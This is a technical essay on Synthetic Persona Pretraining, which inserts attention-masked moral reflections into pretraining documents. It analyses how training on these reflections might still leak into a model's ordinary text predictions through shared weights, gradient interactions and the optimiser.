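# Whether value annotations hidden from the main text still reshape a language model's world modelling

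## What the annotations are and how they are hidden from the text

A value annotation is a short comment, written from a moral point of view, that a developer inserts into one of the documents a language model trains on. For instance, a developer might interrupt a news report about a militia with a first-person sentence remarking that lives are at risk. Developers hope that training a model to write millions of these comments will lead it to keep the same moral outlook when it is later used as an assistant.

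*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) also hides each comment from the rest of the document. A rule inside the network stops the model from using the comment when it processes later words, so the document continues as if the comment weren't there.

The hiding is only partial, because the same network learns both to write the comments and to continue the documents. Training on comments might therefore change the model's predictions about ordinary text, even if the model never uses a comment to predict that text. World modelling means the model's predictions about how documents continue, along with the facts and expectations that those predictions express. Leakage means any change that training on annotations causes in the model's behaviour on ordinary text when no annotation is present.

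### Predicting text, and two ways to mask it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the long first stage of its training, it predicts each token in an enormous body of text from the ones before it. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting model as a very powerful form of auto-complete and argues that a model picks up most of its patterns of reasoning during pretraining.

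The penalty for each prediction is the cross-entropy loss. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss at position t = −log p(token t | tokens before t)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when the right token has a probability of one half, and 4.6 when it has a probability of one in a hundred. Training adds up these losses over a batch of text and computes the gradient, which lists, for each weight in the network, the rate at which the total would change if that weight changed slightly. An optimiser then shifts all the weights a small step in a direction that should lower the total. No weight is reserved for the passage that changed it, so a step that makes one sentence likelier can alter predictions about quite different sentences.

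Within a document, tokens influence one another through attention. In each layer, every token produces three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The network compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and passes the token an average of the values, weighted by those proportions. Causal attention restricts this to the token itself and the tokens before it, because otherwise the model could copy the tokens it is meant to predict. In a standard transformer, which Minder and colleagues use, the content of one token can reach another only through keys and values.

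An attention mask closes that channel for chosen pairs of tokens. It sets their comparison score to minus infinity, which makes the proportion zero, so the later token receives nothing from the earlier one. The model still has to predict the earlier token. A loss mask instead drops chosen tokens from the sum that training minimizes, so the model no longer has to predict them, but later tokens can still use their keys and values.

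Minder and colleagues use both. In a comparison run called Filtered, they keep harmful documents in the training stream so that the batches match those of their other runs, but mask the loss on every token of those documents. In another run, they bring annotated documents back near the end of training and compute the loss only on the comments, so the document serves only as context. It is the attention mask that hides the comment from the text around it.

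### The recipe, step by step

The comments, which Minder and colleagues call reflections, are based on a constitution, a written list of 35 articles under six headings, including dignity and rights, honesty, and governance and power. The team wrote it with AI agents and drew closely on Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. Most articles are moral in the everyday sense, but a few concern knowledge, such as article 3.1, under which claims should match the state of the world as best understood.

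The training corpus is a sample of 500 billion tokens from Dolma 3, a large open collection of mostly web text. A small classifier scores every document for safety from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), and each document scoring 3 or more receives a reflection. The team also adds reflections to a random set of benign documents with the same number of tokens, so that reflections do not appear only beside harmful material. The two sets contain 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the total.

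The "harmful" half contains much milder text than its name suggests. The team had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, rescore 975 documents that the classifier had put in the worst category, and it rated 2.7% of them severe and 61% benign. Typical false alarms were domain-registration records, search-engine spam and source code. The team deliberately accepted these errors, reasoning that a false alarm only adds a comment to harmless text, while a miss leaves harmful text without one.

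For each chosen document, the pipeline picks a random insertion point, which splits the document into a prefix and a continuation. The probability of picking a point rises steadily over the first fifth of the document and stays flat after that, which keeps comments from landing where there is little to comment on. Another language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, receives the constitution, a set of writing guidelines and the prefix, and writes the reflection. It never receives the continuation, so the reflection contains no information from it. Its instructions are to judge what has already appeared and not to guess what comes next.

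Reflections average 53 tokens, with a maximum of 128. They cite articles of the constitution by number where a theme applies. For harmless text, the prompt specifies one very short sentence acknowledging that nothing is at stake. About a tenth of reflections contain a planted fact about the commenting persona, such as its name or its home laboratory, left over from a check that the team later abandoned.

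A special marker token before each reflection signals the change of speaker. This marker is used because it later opens the assistant's turns in conversation. In a final stage of training on dialogues, Minder and colleagues attach the assistant role to the character who wrote the reflections, a process they call persona binding. They report that the resulting assistants follow the constitution more closely than assistants built on unannotated text.

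During pretraining the loss covers the original document and the reflection alike, leaving out only the marker. For one annotated document, the quantity that training lowers is

total loss = Σ −log p(text token | earlier text) + Σ −log p(reflection token | prefix, marker, earlier reflection)

The reflection does not appear in the first sum because of the attention mask, but the same weights produce the probabilities in both sums.

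The reflections add 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.55% of the training mix, but make up nearly 5% of an annotated document of average length. Roughly one in five of the 2,048-token training windows holds an annotated document. The schedule interleaves these windows with the others throughout the run, so a batch of 960 contains close to 200 of them. The team trained two sizes of model this way, one with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and one with 3 billion weights on the full 500 billion.

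### One annotated document

The team has published a 2,000-row extract of its pilot data under the name *reflection sample 2k*. In one row, the document is a 332-token newspaper report from the Bosnian war about mujahedin fighters operating near the British base at Vitez. It scored 3 for safety. The reflection comes after the first 254 tokens of the report, and the remaining 78 follow it. In the reflection, the first-person voice notes the arrival of fighters with heavy anti-tank rockets and says this raises concerns under article 2.1, on physical safety.

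| Part | What it can read | Position numbers | Carries loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix: first 254 tokens of the report | Earlier prefix tokens | 1 to 254 | Yes |
| Marker: one token | The prefix | 255 | No |
| Reflection: one first-person sentence | The prefix, the marker and its own earlier tokens | 256 onwards | Yes |
| Continuation: last 78 tokens of the report | The prefix and its own earlier tokens | 255 to 332 | Yes |
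| Padding: the unused rest of the window | Nothing of use | None that matter | No |

The position numbers of the reflection and the continuation both start at about 255. This numbering is the second half of how the reflection is hidden. The models encode order with RoPE, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that the comparison between two tokens reflects the distance between them. If the numbering had continued through the reflection, every word of the continuation would have been about forty positions too far from the prefix, and the model could have detected the gap without attending to the reflection. Minder and colleagues restart the numbering at the insertion point, so the distances are the same as in the original report.

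In ordinary training, the prediction for each token comes from the token just before it. For the first token of the continuation, that is the last token of the reflection, so scoring this prediction in the usual way would train the model to predict part of the news report from the comment. Minder and colleagues write that the continuation is never conditioned on the reflection, which suggests that their code deals with this, but they don't explain how in their description of the mask. The problem would affect at most one token per document.

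According to the model card for *t0-3b-base*, dlab-spp's finished 3-billion-weight model, the two adjustments are meant to "keep the reflection from changing the continuation of the original document". This is accurate about which text is visible when the model predicts the continuation, but it doesn't cover how the reflections affect the weights.

### Designs that leave the comment readable

Most earlier attempts to put values into pretraining text did not hide the annotations. In the oldest of these designs, from a 2023 paper on pretraining with human preferences, Korbak and colleagues placed control tokens before stretches of text to label them good or bad, and the model learned to predict the text given the label. The label has to be visible to the model because a developer later steers it by supplying the "good" token. Annotation-anchored training, a method from 2026, also leaves its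 annotations visible to the model when it predicts later text.

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) use annotations that are closer to reflections, though far shorter. They split each document into segments of up to about a hundred words and use a small safety classifier to label each one "Safe", or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. They insert each label into the text right after its segment. After an unsafe label, they also add the token that ends a document, so that the model learns to stop there. They want the model to monitor its own output and halt, so the labels have to affect what comes next, and a mask like the one in Synthetic Persona Pretraining would defeat the purpose. They report that this training makes the model more resistant to several kinds of attack.

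Researchers can measure the effect of a readable label by running the same model with and without the label and comparing the predictions. This doesn't work for hidden reflections, because they affect the model's predictions of ordinary text only through its weights. Measuring their effect requires a second model that never trained on reflections.

### Why a developer would want the text left alone

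Minder and colleagues describe a setup in which the model learns what the world is like from the document and what the assistant values from the reflection. What happens in the world can differ from what the assistant would want to happen. Someone who asks a model how a militia is likely to behave next month wants an answer based on how militias behave, and a model that had learned to expect decency wherever a comment had called for it would give a less accurate one. The documents that people later give a model also come without comments, so a model that had come to rely on comments to predict text would no longer have them.

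The quality of the comments is another reason to hide them, since few developers would want the prediction of real text to depend on the worst ones. A mid-sized model wrote them at about four documents a second per machine, and some are peculiar. In the published sample, a fragment of a web server's log has the worst possible safety score, yet the model wrote in its reflection that the raw data involves no ethical obligations.

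Commercial interest supports the same conclusion, at least for some developers. Aydin and colleagues concede that companies may value a neutral pretrained model because they can adapt it to many products, and that a model pretrained with values might be harder to adapt. But they doubt that an unaligned model is neutral.

Synthetic Persona Pretraining sets out to realise a proposal by Aydin and colleagues, who want values, knowledge and skills to be "intrinsically much harder to separate", so that nobody can strip out the values and keep the rest. Their example of training text has a visible frame, in which a first-person voice says that it is reading *Moby Dick* today before the novel begins. On this view, some leakage is the goal. The mask in the later recipe fits poorly with that aim, and whether leakage is a fault depends on which behaviour it affects.

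### Three kinds of leakage

The Vitez report can serve as an example for all of them. Suppose a model has trained on many annotated war reports and now receives a new one, with no marker or comment anywhere in the context window.

Factual leakage would appear in the model's answers about how things are or were, such as where the fighters came from or what weapons they carried. Value comments could affect these answers because some reflections assess factual claims. One in the published sample responds to a web article claiming that daratumumab treats Hallermann's syndrome, and it raises "serious questions about factual accuracy" under article 3.1. A model trained to write such doubts might become less likely to affirm that claim when it completes medical text. It might also become somewhat less likely to affirm medical claims in general, including true ones.

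Predictive leakage would appear in a model's predictions about what happens next. The Vitez report mentions that the Bosnian army was having difficulty controlling the fighters. A model with predictive leakage might give too much probability to a next paragraph in which order returns or, after training on so many comments about danger, to one in which things go badly. The direction of the shift is not obvious in advance. Leakage is also not harmful by definition, since it could make the model's predictions more accurate.

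Tonal leakage would change the moral tone of the model's continuation but not the facts or events. The model would describe the same ambush in more reproachful words, or add a sentence regretting it. This seems the most likely kind of leakage, given what the reflections consist of. It is also the least harmful for many uses, though a novelist or a historian working with the model might disagree.

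Changes in a model's wording need to be distinguished from changes in what it predicts about the world, because a single average over next-token predictions combines the two. A model that now writes "atrocity" where it used to write "attack" has changed its probabilities, perhaps by a lot, while still predicting the same events. A wrong answer about a drug, by contrast, may change only a token or two.

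A change in values does not count as leakage when the marker is present and the model is speaking as the assistant, because the developers intended that change. A difference from another company's model is not evidence of leakage either, because the two models will have trained on different text. Leakage should be measured against a twin model, trained on the same documents in the same order and differing only in the annotations. The unannotated run that Minder and colleagues call Vanilla is close to such a twin, because its windows hold the same documents in the same order, with padding where the reflections would have gone.

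## What the mask guarantees and which routes stay open

As long as the weights stay fixed, the attention mask ensures that the model makes exactly the same predictions for the main text with or without the annotation. But training changes the weights, and every annotation contributes to that change.

### Why the annotation cannot reach the continuation

If a fixed model runs twice on the same document, once plain and once with a marker and a masked annotation inserted, each token of the main text has the same hidden state in both runs. The hidden state is a list of numbers that the model holds for each token, updates at every layer, and finally uses to predict the next token. One can show that these states match by working up layer by layer from the bottom.

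Before the first layer, a token's hidden state is its embedding, the list of numbers the model stores for that vocabulary item. The embedding depends only on which token it is, because these models encode position later, inside attention. So a token starts with the same hidden state in both runs.

Now suppose they are still equal on entering some layer. With v for the values and s for the comparison scores, attention passes token i this average:

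average for token i = Σ exp(s_ij) v_j / Σ exp(s_ij), summed over the tokens j

A prefix token attends only to itself and earlier prefix tokens. Their states and position numbers are the same in both runs, so the average is too. A continuation token also comes after the annotation, but the mask makes exp(s_ij) zero for every annotation token, so the annotation drops out of both sums. The sums then cover only the prefix and the continuation up to that token, at the same distances as in the plain document, because the position numbers restart where the prefix ended. The other operations in a layer work on each token separately, so the prefix and continuation states are still the same in both runs after the layer. The same reasoning applies to every layer above.

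The mask also prevents information from passing from the annotation to the continuation through an intermediate token. Such a token would have to attend to the annotation and be visible to the continuation. Prefix tokens come too early to attend to the annotation, and the mask keeps continuation tokens from doing so. That leaves only the annotation's own tokens, which the mask hides from the continuation.

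The proof relies on some choices that another developer might not make. Minder and colleagues train without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and would make any two runs differ. They cap the text of an annotated document at 1,920 tokens and reserve 128 for the reflection, so a reflection never pushes text out of the window. They also give each annotated document its own window. If they packed several into one window, as they do with the rest of the corpus, the mask would also have to cover the documents that follow.

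Attention must also be the only channel between tokens. Some mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, limit how many tokens each sub-network accepts. An annotation token could then take a text token's place in a sub-network, which would change the text token's hidden state even though it never attended to the annotation. The models here have no such router, but many larger ones do.

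A developer can use the proof to test an implementation. Replacing the annotation with a completely different one should leave the text predictions unchanged up to rounding error, and a larger change points to a bug. A correct implementation passes this test even if there is plenty of leakage.

### The first token after the annotation

The proof covers the hidden states of text tokens, but by default the model would predict the first token of the continuation from the last hidden state of the reflection. A developer could exclude that token from the loss and give up a little training text. The neatest fix is to compute that token's loss from the output at the last prefix token. That output is otherwise unused, because the next stored token is the marker, which is excluded from the loss.

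Minder and colleagues' description fits this fix best, because they exclude only the marker from the loss and keep the continuation independent of the reflection. Their code would confirm this. They say they are releasing all their code, but their footnote on the customised training software links to the standard version of Megatron-LM, and EPFL DLAB's overview of the release lists datasets, models and evaluations but no code repository.

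The published weights might show whether the team left the default in place. If it did, the 3-billion-parameter model was trained about 51 million times to resume a document straight after a reflection. It should then continue the interrupted text fluently when given a prefix, a marker and a finished reflection. The answer matters little, because the token in question makes up about one in a thousand tokens in annotated documents and one in ten thousand in the whole corpus.

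Excluding the marker from the loss probably matters more. In an earlier post on the method, Minder and colleagues call this gating and explain that the model never learns to produce the marker. If the marker had been included in the loss, the model would have been trained to predict it after the last token of every prefix. Markers make up about one token in ten thousand, so the model would have moved roughly that much probability away from ordinary words, and more in text that looks harmful. The loss mask prevents this direct form of leakage.

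### How two identical models drift apart

The proof holds for any setting of the weights. An annotated document therefore has exactly the same text loss as the plain document, and the gradient of that loss is the same as well. Suppose an annotated model and its twin start from identical weights θ and take one plain gradient step of size η on the same batch:

twin: θ − η g_text

annotated model: θ − η (g_text + g_annotation)

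The weights now differ by η times the annotation gradient, and any leakage at this point comes from that difference. For a small step, the text loss of the annotated model differs from the twin's by about

−η (g_text · g_annotation)

where the dot stands for multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the products. A positive sum means that the annotations have helped the model predict the text. A negative sum is gradient conflict, and the annotations have made text prediction worse. If the sum is zero, the gradients are orthogonal and the average loss hardly moves. Predictions for individual tokens can still shift in that case, as long as the gains and losses cancel. A model might become better at sports reports and worse at war reports with no visible change in its average.

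From the second step on, the two models have different weights, so their text gradients also differ. A small initial difference can grow or shrink over the 254,313 steps of the larger run. How closely the gradients align in practice has to be measured.

### Routes through the weights

The most obvious route is through the weights, which the network shares between comments and main text. The same matrices produce queries, keys and values in the reflection and in the news report, and the same feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time, are used for both. Training the model to write that anti-tank rockets raise concerns about physical safety therefore changes the weights it uses to read and continue every other text about rockets.

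The reflection can also affect the continuation through the prefix, though this route is less obvious. Gradients flow backwards along the paths that information took forwards. Because the reflection reads the prefix's keys and values, its loss sends gradients into the computation that produced them, which is all the processing of the prefix except the end of the last layer. Training therefore favours encodings of the prefix that make the moral comment easier to predict, and the continuation reads the same encodings. The mask stops the continuation's loss from reaching the reflection's positions, because the continuation takes no information from them, but it doesn't stop the reflection's loss from reaching the prefix.

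In the Vitez report, the model might learn to encode the fighters' arrival with more emphasis on danger. A continuation token that attends to the report would pick up that emphasis even though the mask blocks it from attending to the comment. Minder and colleagues at least partly intend this. In the earlier post, they hypothesise that random placement forces the model to keep "value-aware representations" throughout a document, since a comment could come at any point. Whether it does is an empirical question, but if so, the mask can't keep the continuation from using those representations.

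Both models also have tied embeddings: the table of vectors that represents tokens on the way in also scores candidate tokens on the way out. In the 3-billion-weight model it has 49,280 rows of 3,072 numbers, about 151 million weights or 5% of the total. When the model predicts a reflection token from a hidden state h, the gradient for the row of token v is

(p_v − 1) h if v is the correct token, and p_v h otherwise

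where p_v is the probability that the model gave to v. A training step thus moves the correct token's row towards h and all the others slightly away from it. Learning to write "harm" in reflections changes the vector with which the model reads "harm" in a crime report, and to a lesser degree the vectors of words that no reflection contains. With separate tables the reflections and the documents would still share an output table, but a change there would not directly alter how the model reads its input.

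The unannotated run is a slightly imperfect control because its vocabulary is different. According to dlab-spp, the annotated model's vocabulary includes the marker and some extra tokens for the constitution. Minder and colleagues train the unannotated model with the original vocabulary, so it never has to learn that those extra tokens don't occur in ordinary text.

### Coupling through the optimiser

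Even if the two gradients were orthogonal at every step, gradient clipping would still let the annotations affect the text update. Minder and colleagues shrink any gradient longer than 1.0 to that length, measured over all the weights at once. Suppose the text gradient has length 1.0 and the annotations add an orthogonal part of length 0.5. The total length is then √(1.0² + 0.5²) = 1.12, so clipping cuts the whole gradient by 11%, including the text part, which the twin trained without the annotations would have applied in full.

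AdamW, the optimiser Minder and colleagues use, adds another link between the annotation and text gradients by giving every weight its own step size. It divides a running average of the weight's gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. If a weight's text gradient is always 1 and its annotation gradient alternates between +1 and −1, the annotation gradients cancel out in the first average, which stays near 1. But the combined gradient alternates between 2 and 0, so its mean square is 2, and the weight moves at 1/√2, or 71%, of the speed it would have had without annotations. With the paper's settings, the average of squares covers roughly the last 20 steps, so a batch with unusually strong annotation gradients slows learning for a while afterwards.

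AdamW's separate step sizes for each weight can also undo orthogonality. Suppose the text gradient on two weights is (1, 1) and the annotation gradient is (1, −1), so their dot product is zero. If the second weight's step size is a third of the first's, the annotation's contribution to the step becomes proportional to (1, −⅓). Its dot product with the text gradient is now ⅔, so the annotation lowers the text loss. Other step sizes could make it raise the loss. The angle between raw gradients can therefore be misleading about what a training step does.

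How the training program averages the loss matters less. If it divides the total by the number of tokens that carry loss in the batch, the reflections reduce each text token's weight by about half a percent. AdamW largely cancels this, since multiplying every gradient by the same constant barely changes its steps. Averaging within each document first would be a little worse, because the text of annotated documents would lose about 5% of its weight relative to the rest of the corpus, which AdamW can't correct.

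Outsiders cannot find out how large these effects were in the actual run, because the checkpoints from dlab-spp contain the model's weights but not the optimiser's state.

### Why an ideal learner would not leak

The existence of these routes doesn't prove that much travels along them, and there is a good argument that nothing has to. It starts from the fact that cross-entropy can be minimised separately for each context. Let p be the true distribution of the next token in some context and q the model's prediction. The average loss there is

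average loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can reduce. The second term is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only when they match.

A marker precedes every annotation token, and the mask hides markers from every ordinary text token, except possibly the first token of a continuation. Leaving that exception aside, the model never predicts annotations and ordinary text from the same context. A model with unlimited capacity, unlimited data and enough training to reach the optimum could therefore match the true distribution for each. It would predict ordinary text exactly as it would have without annotations, and it would produce annotations only after a marker.

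The mask supports this argument by keeping the continuation unmarked. Without it, the model would treat everything after a reflection as text that follows a moral comment. Since the recipe annotates every harmful-looking document, the model would get little practice with the later parts of such documents without a comment before them.

An ideal learner could also learn the full intended persona, because the assistant's turns in conversation open with the same marker. So if assistants trained this way follow the constitution more closely, that alone is not evidence of leakage.

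The argument is valid, and it is a reason to be wary of assuming that leakage is large. But it assumes a learner with unlimited capacity, data and training time. Real models are limited in all three, and each limit makes leakage possible.

### A model with one or two weights

A toy example makes this easier to see. Suppose the whole model is a single number w. The text is best predicted when w = 1 and the annotations when w = 2. Squared error stands in for the real loss, and the annotations count for a tenth as much as the text:

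loss = ½(w − 1)² + 0.1 × ½(w − 2)²

The slope is zero when (w − 1) + 0.1(w − 2) = 0, which gives w = 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09. Fitting the text alone would give w = 1, but further training won't return w to that value because the model lacks the capacity to treat the two cases differently. Minder and colleagues also mention capacity as one possible reason, besides chance, for a small drop in capabilities in their larger models with late annotations.

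Now add a second weight b that is active only at annotation positions, so that the model predicts w for text and w + b for annotations. It stands for whatever a network can switch on once it has seen the marker. With equal weight on both objectives the loss is

loss = ½(w − 1)² + ½(w + b − 2)²

The best solution is w = 1 and b = 1, which makes both errors zero. Like the ideal learner, this small model has no leakage at the optimum.

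The path to the optimum is another matter. Start both weights at zero and let each move at a speed equal to minus its slope, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. At first both objectives push w upwards, and it rises faster than it would for text alone. When it reaches 1, b is still too small, so the annotations keep pushing. The solution for w is

w(t) = 1 − 1.171 e^(−2.618t) + 0.171 e^(−0.382t)

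and for a twin trained on text alone it is 1 − e^(−t).

| Time | Twin: w | With annotations: w | With annotations: b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 1.03 | 0.76 |
| 1.7 | 0.82 | 1.08 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

When the annotated model peaks at about 1.08, it is closer to the text's target than the twin, which has only reached 0.82. From around t = 2.9 onward, the twin predicts the text better. Someone who compared the two models only once could therefore conclude that annotations help or that they hurt, depending on when in training they looked. The early benefit is specific to this example, where both objectives happen to push the model in the same direction at first.

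Giving the annotations less weight reduces the overshoot less than one might expect. When they have a tenth of the text's weight, w still peaks at about 1.05. The excess also lasts longer, taking about 11 units of time to shrink by a factor of e, compared with 2.6 before. This is because b now learns more slowly and takes longer to bring w back down.

The order of training also affects leakage. Suppose the model first learns the text perfectly, so that w = 1 and b = 0, and then trains on annotations alone. Both weights receive the same updates, so they close the gap equally and end at w = 1.5 and b = 0.5. This is far more leakage than in any of the mixed runs. A model that had already learned b = 1 would not change at all. In some runs, Minder and colleagues bring annotated documents back near the end, with loss only on the comments. These runs are a milder case because the model also continues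 to train on ordinary text. Still, the toy model suggests that late annotations should disturb text prediction more in a model that has not trained on annotations before.

### When training is finished and leakage remains

In the two-weight model, the overshoot disappears with enough training, but a small penalty on large weights can make some leakage permanent. Adding 0.1 × ½(w² + b²) to the loss moves the optimum to w = 0.99, compared with 0.91 for a twin under the same penalty. This happens because the penalty is smaller when w and b both help fit the annotations than when b does so alone. Minder and colleagues do apply weight decay, which also pulls weights towards zero, but the toy model's numbers don't carry over to their setting.

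Finite data leaves a gap between the ideal learner and a real model, regardless of the penalty. The ideal learner knows the true distribution for every context. Almost any passage longer than a few words is new to a real model, so it has to extrapolate from its training data, which now includes annotations. The marker perfectly separates annotations from other text in that data, but the network doesn't have to rely on the marker alone. It could also learn to associate commenting with a first-person voice and moral vocabulary, both of which occur in ordinary writing.

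The documents in *reflection sample 2k* include an opinion column by Robert Reich about the danger of oligarchy. Suppose a similar new column, with no marker, activates the annotation weight b at 0.3 of full strength. With w = 1 and b = 1, the model predicts 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3, while the twin, which never trained b and still has it at zero, predicts 1. More passes over the same documents would not close this gap, because both models already fit their training text perfectly. Training on more columns like the new one would close it, because the text loss would then push the model to keep b switched off on them.

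## When annotation training helps or harms text prediction

Whether annotation training improves or worsens text prediction depends mainly on the angle between the annotation and text gradients. Researchers who train one network on several tasks have measured such angles for years, but rarely for annotations.

### The effect of one small step

The first-order formula for the gap between an annotated model and its twin rests on a standard approximation. If the weights θ change by a small amount Δ, the average text loss L_text becomes

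L_text(θ + Δ) ≈ L_text(θ) + g_text · Δ

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use this expansion to estimate what a safety update will do to a model's general skills. For a plain step on the annotation loss, Δ = −η g_annotation, which gives

change in L_text ≈ −η |g_text| |g_annotation| cos φ

where |g| is the length of a gradient and φ is the angle between the two. The cosine runs from 1 for identical directions to −1 for opposite ones. It decides whether the text loss falls or rises, while the lengths and the learning rate η decide by how much. The formula is symmetric, so to first order a step on the annotations lowers the text loss by exactly as much as a step on the text lowers the annotation loss.

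In this example, a model has two weights, a text gradient of (3, 4) and a learning rate of 0.01. The last column of the table adds a correction for curvature.

| Annotation gradient | Dot product | Cosine | First-order change in text loss | Change including curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 24 | 0.96 | −0.24 | −0.2275 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.0125 |
| (0, −5) | −20 | −0.80 | +0.20 | +0.2125 |

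The correction is the next term of the expansion, ½ η² g_annotationᵀ H g_annotation, where the matrix H describes how sharply the text loss curves in each direction. The table uses a curvature of 10 in every direction, which adds ½ × 0.01² × 10 × 25 = 0.0125 to each row, so an orthogonal annotation gradient raises the text loss slightly. The term grows with the square of the learning rate. At η = 0.2, the aligned gradient in the top row would raise the text loss by 0.2, because the step would carry the weights past the minimum in that direction and up the other side.

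In real training, the text and annotation steps happen together, which adds the term η² g_textᵀ H g_annotation. When the two gradients agree along a sharply curved direction, the combined step overshoots more than either would alone.

### From one step to a whole run

Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, measure the effect of a step directly instead of estimating it from gradients. They take a trial step on task i alone, recompute the loss of task j on the same batch, and define the affinity of i onto j as

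affinity = 1 − (loss of j after the step on i) / (loss of j before it)

If the text loss in the example above starts at 3, the affinities of the annotations onto the text are 0.076, −0.004 and −0.071. This measure includes curvature, and the affinity of the annotations onto the text can differ from that of the text onto the annotations. Fifty and colleagues average the measure over training and use the average to decide which tasks should share a network.

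Their experiments also show why a single measurement is unreliable. On nine attributes of face photographs, groupings based on the whole training run beat random groupings by 5.1%, but groupings based on the first quarter beat them by only 3.7%. An attribute's most helpful partner sometimes changed during training. Doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size also changed which attributes belonged together. In the first steps, every task seemed to help every other by a similar amount, so an early measurement would have overstated the benefit. These image classifiers were far smaller than a language model, but the effect doesn't seem specific to images.

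Gradient agreement also depends on a network's earlier training. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) compares language models with randomly initialised networks as both learn to predict time series. In the language models, the gradients of different examples agreed from the first step. In the random networks, the average cosine between gradients stayed near zero until somewhere between step 64 and step 256, when the loss began to fall. Comments introduced late in pretraining are therefore learned under different gradient conditions from comments introduced at the start, and a cosine measured in one case is weak evidence about the other.

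### Gradient surgery

When two gradients conflict, a developer can edit them before applying the step. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced the best-known method, PCGrad. If the cosine between two gradients is negative, PCGrad removes from each the part that points against the other:

g_i ← g_i − (g_i · g_j / |g_j|²) g_j

In the bottom row of the table, PCGrad turns the annotation gradient (0, −5) into (2.4, −1.8) and the text gradient (3, 4) into (3, 0). Their sum, (5.4, −1.8), lowers the text loss by 9η to first order, compared with 5η for the plain sum, (3, −1). If the cosine between the original gradients is zero or positive, PCGrad changes nothing. A one-sided version edits only one gradient to protect the other objective.

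Following the summed gradient still lowers the summed loss when the tasks' gradients conflict, so Yu and colleagues don't regard conflict as harmful in itself. They expect damage when conflict coincides with a large difference in gradient length and with high curvature, a combination they call the tragic triad. The longer gradient then dominates the step, and curvature makes its task improve less and the other task worsen more than the first-order formula predicts.

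They also prove a condition under which one PCGrad step beats one plain step. Besides enough curvature and a large enough learning rate, it requires

cos φ ≤ −2 |g_1| |g_2| / (|g_1|² + |g_2|²)

If the two gradients are equally long, the right-hand side is −1, so the condition holds only if they point in exactly opposite directions. If the annotation gradient is a tenth as long as the text gradient, the cosine must be about −0.2 or lower. At a cosine of −0.1, the annotation gradient can be at most a twentieth as long. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so surgery may still help when it isn't met, though the proof doesn't guarantee that.

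*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and works well only when it applies its projections in random order, which suggests that the "conflicting" part of a gradient is not always the part to remove. The order makes no difference with two objectives, such as text and annotations.

### Cosines in fine-tuned models

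The closest measurements to the annotation case come from safety fine-tuning. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the gradient from a customer's fine-tuning data with the gradient from a safety objective. With clean data, the cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.02. It fell to −0.05 when a quarter of the examples were harmful, to −0.09 when half were, and to −0.16 when all were.

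A cosine of −0.16 is far from chance, even though its angle of 99 degrees is close to a right angle. With a million weights, two random directions typically have a cosine of about a thousandth in size. Behaviour can also change a great deal at cosines as small as −0.16. When Yi and colleagues tested a defence that mixes safety examples into the customer's data, unsafe answers rose from 3.1% to 37.5% as the harmful share rose from 5% to 25%.

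The comparison with annotations is loose. Harmful fine-tuning data and safety data call for different answers to the same kind of prompt, so the model cannot fit both. The marker before each reflection lets the model avoid that conflict, which is a reason to expect less of it from annotations, at least once the model has learned what the marker means.

An average over the whole network can also hide conflict inside it. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, looked at individual attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer. Using 500 harmful prompts and 500 general-knowledge questions, they computed for each head

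conflict = (1 − cos φ) / 2

and multiplied it by a measure of how much general ability, relative to refusal, depends on that head. They then gave three models safety training in only a quarter of their heads at a time. The table shows average scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, in per cent.

| Model | Before training | Highest-scoring quarter trained | Random quarter trained | Lowest-scoring quarter trained |
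|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.1 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.9 | 54.8 | 70.5 | 73.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.5 | 19.3 | 30.9 | 32.5 |

Safety improved by roughly similar amounts whichever quarter Cai and colleagues trained, so the difference in lost ability comes from where they made the updates. The score, computed beforehand, correlated with the loss of ability at between 0.73 and 0.95. But it combines gradient conflict with sensitivity, and they consider conflict alone insufficient to predict damage. They also trained only the weights that produce queries, so the map leaves out the feed-forward blocks and most of the attention weights.

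*Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) reports a similar pattern in reinforcement learning on several subjects at once. The whole-model cosine between mathematics and question answering stayed close to zero throughout, even though mathematics performance later dropped. Some attention and feed-forward modules showed steady conflict and others steady agreement, and these cancelled out in the whole-model cosine. A whole-model cosine near zero between comments and text would therefore be weak evidence that training on one does not affect the other.

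### Cosines during pretraining

All of those models had finished pretraining before their gradients were measured. The most useful evidence on pretraining itself comes from Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *PiKE*. They trained a model with a billion weights on six languages and one with 750 million weights on six kinds of English text, and recorded the cosines between the gradients from different sources during training. The cosine between languages seldom fell below −0.1, and it was higher for related languages such as English and German. The cosine between kinds of English text stayed mostly positive. Similarity started high and declined as training went on.

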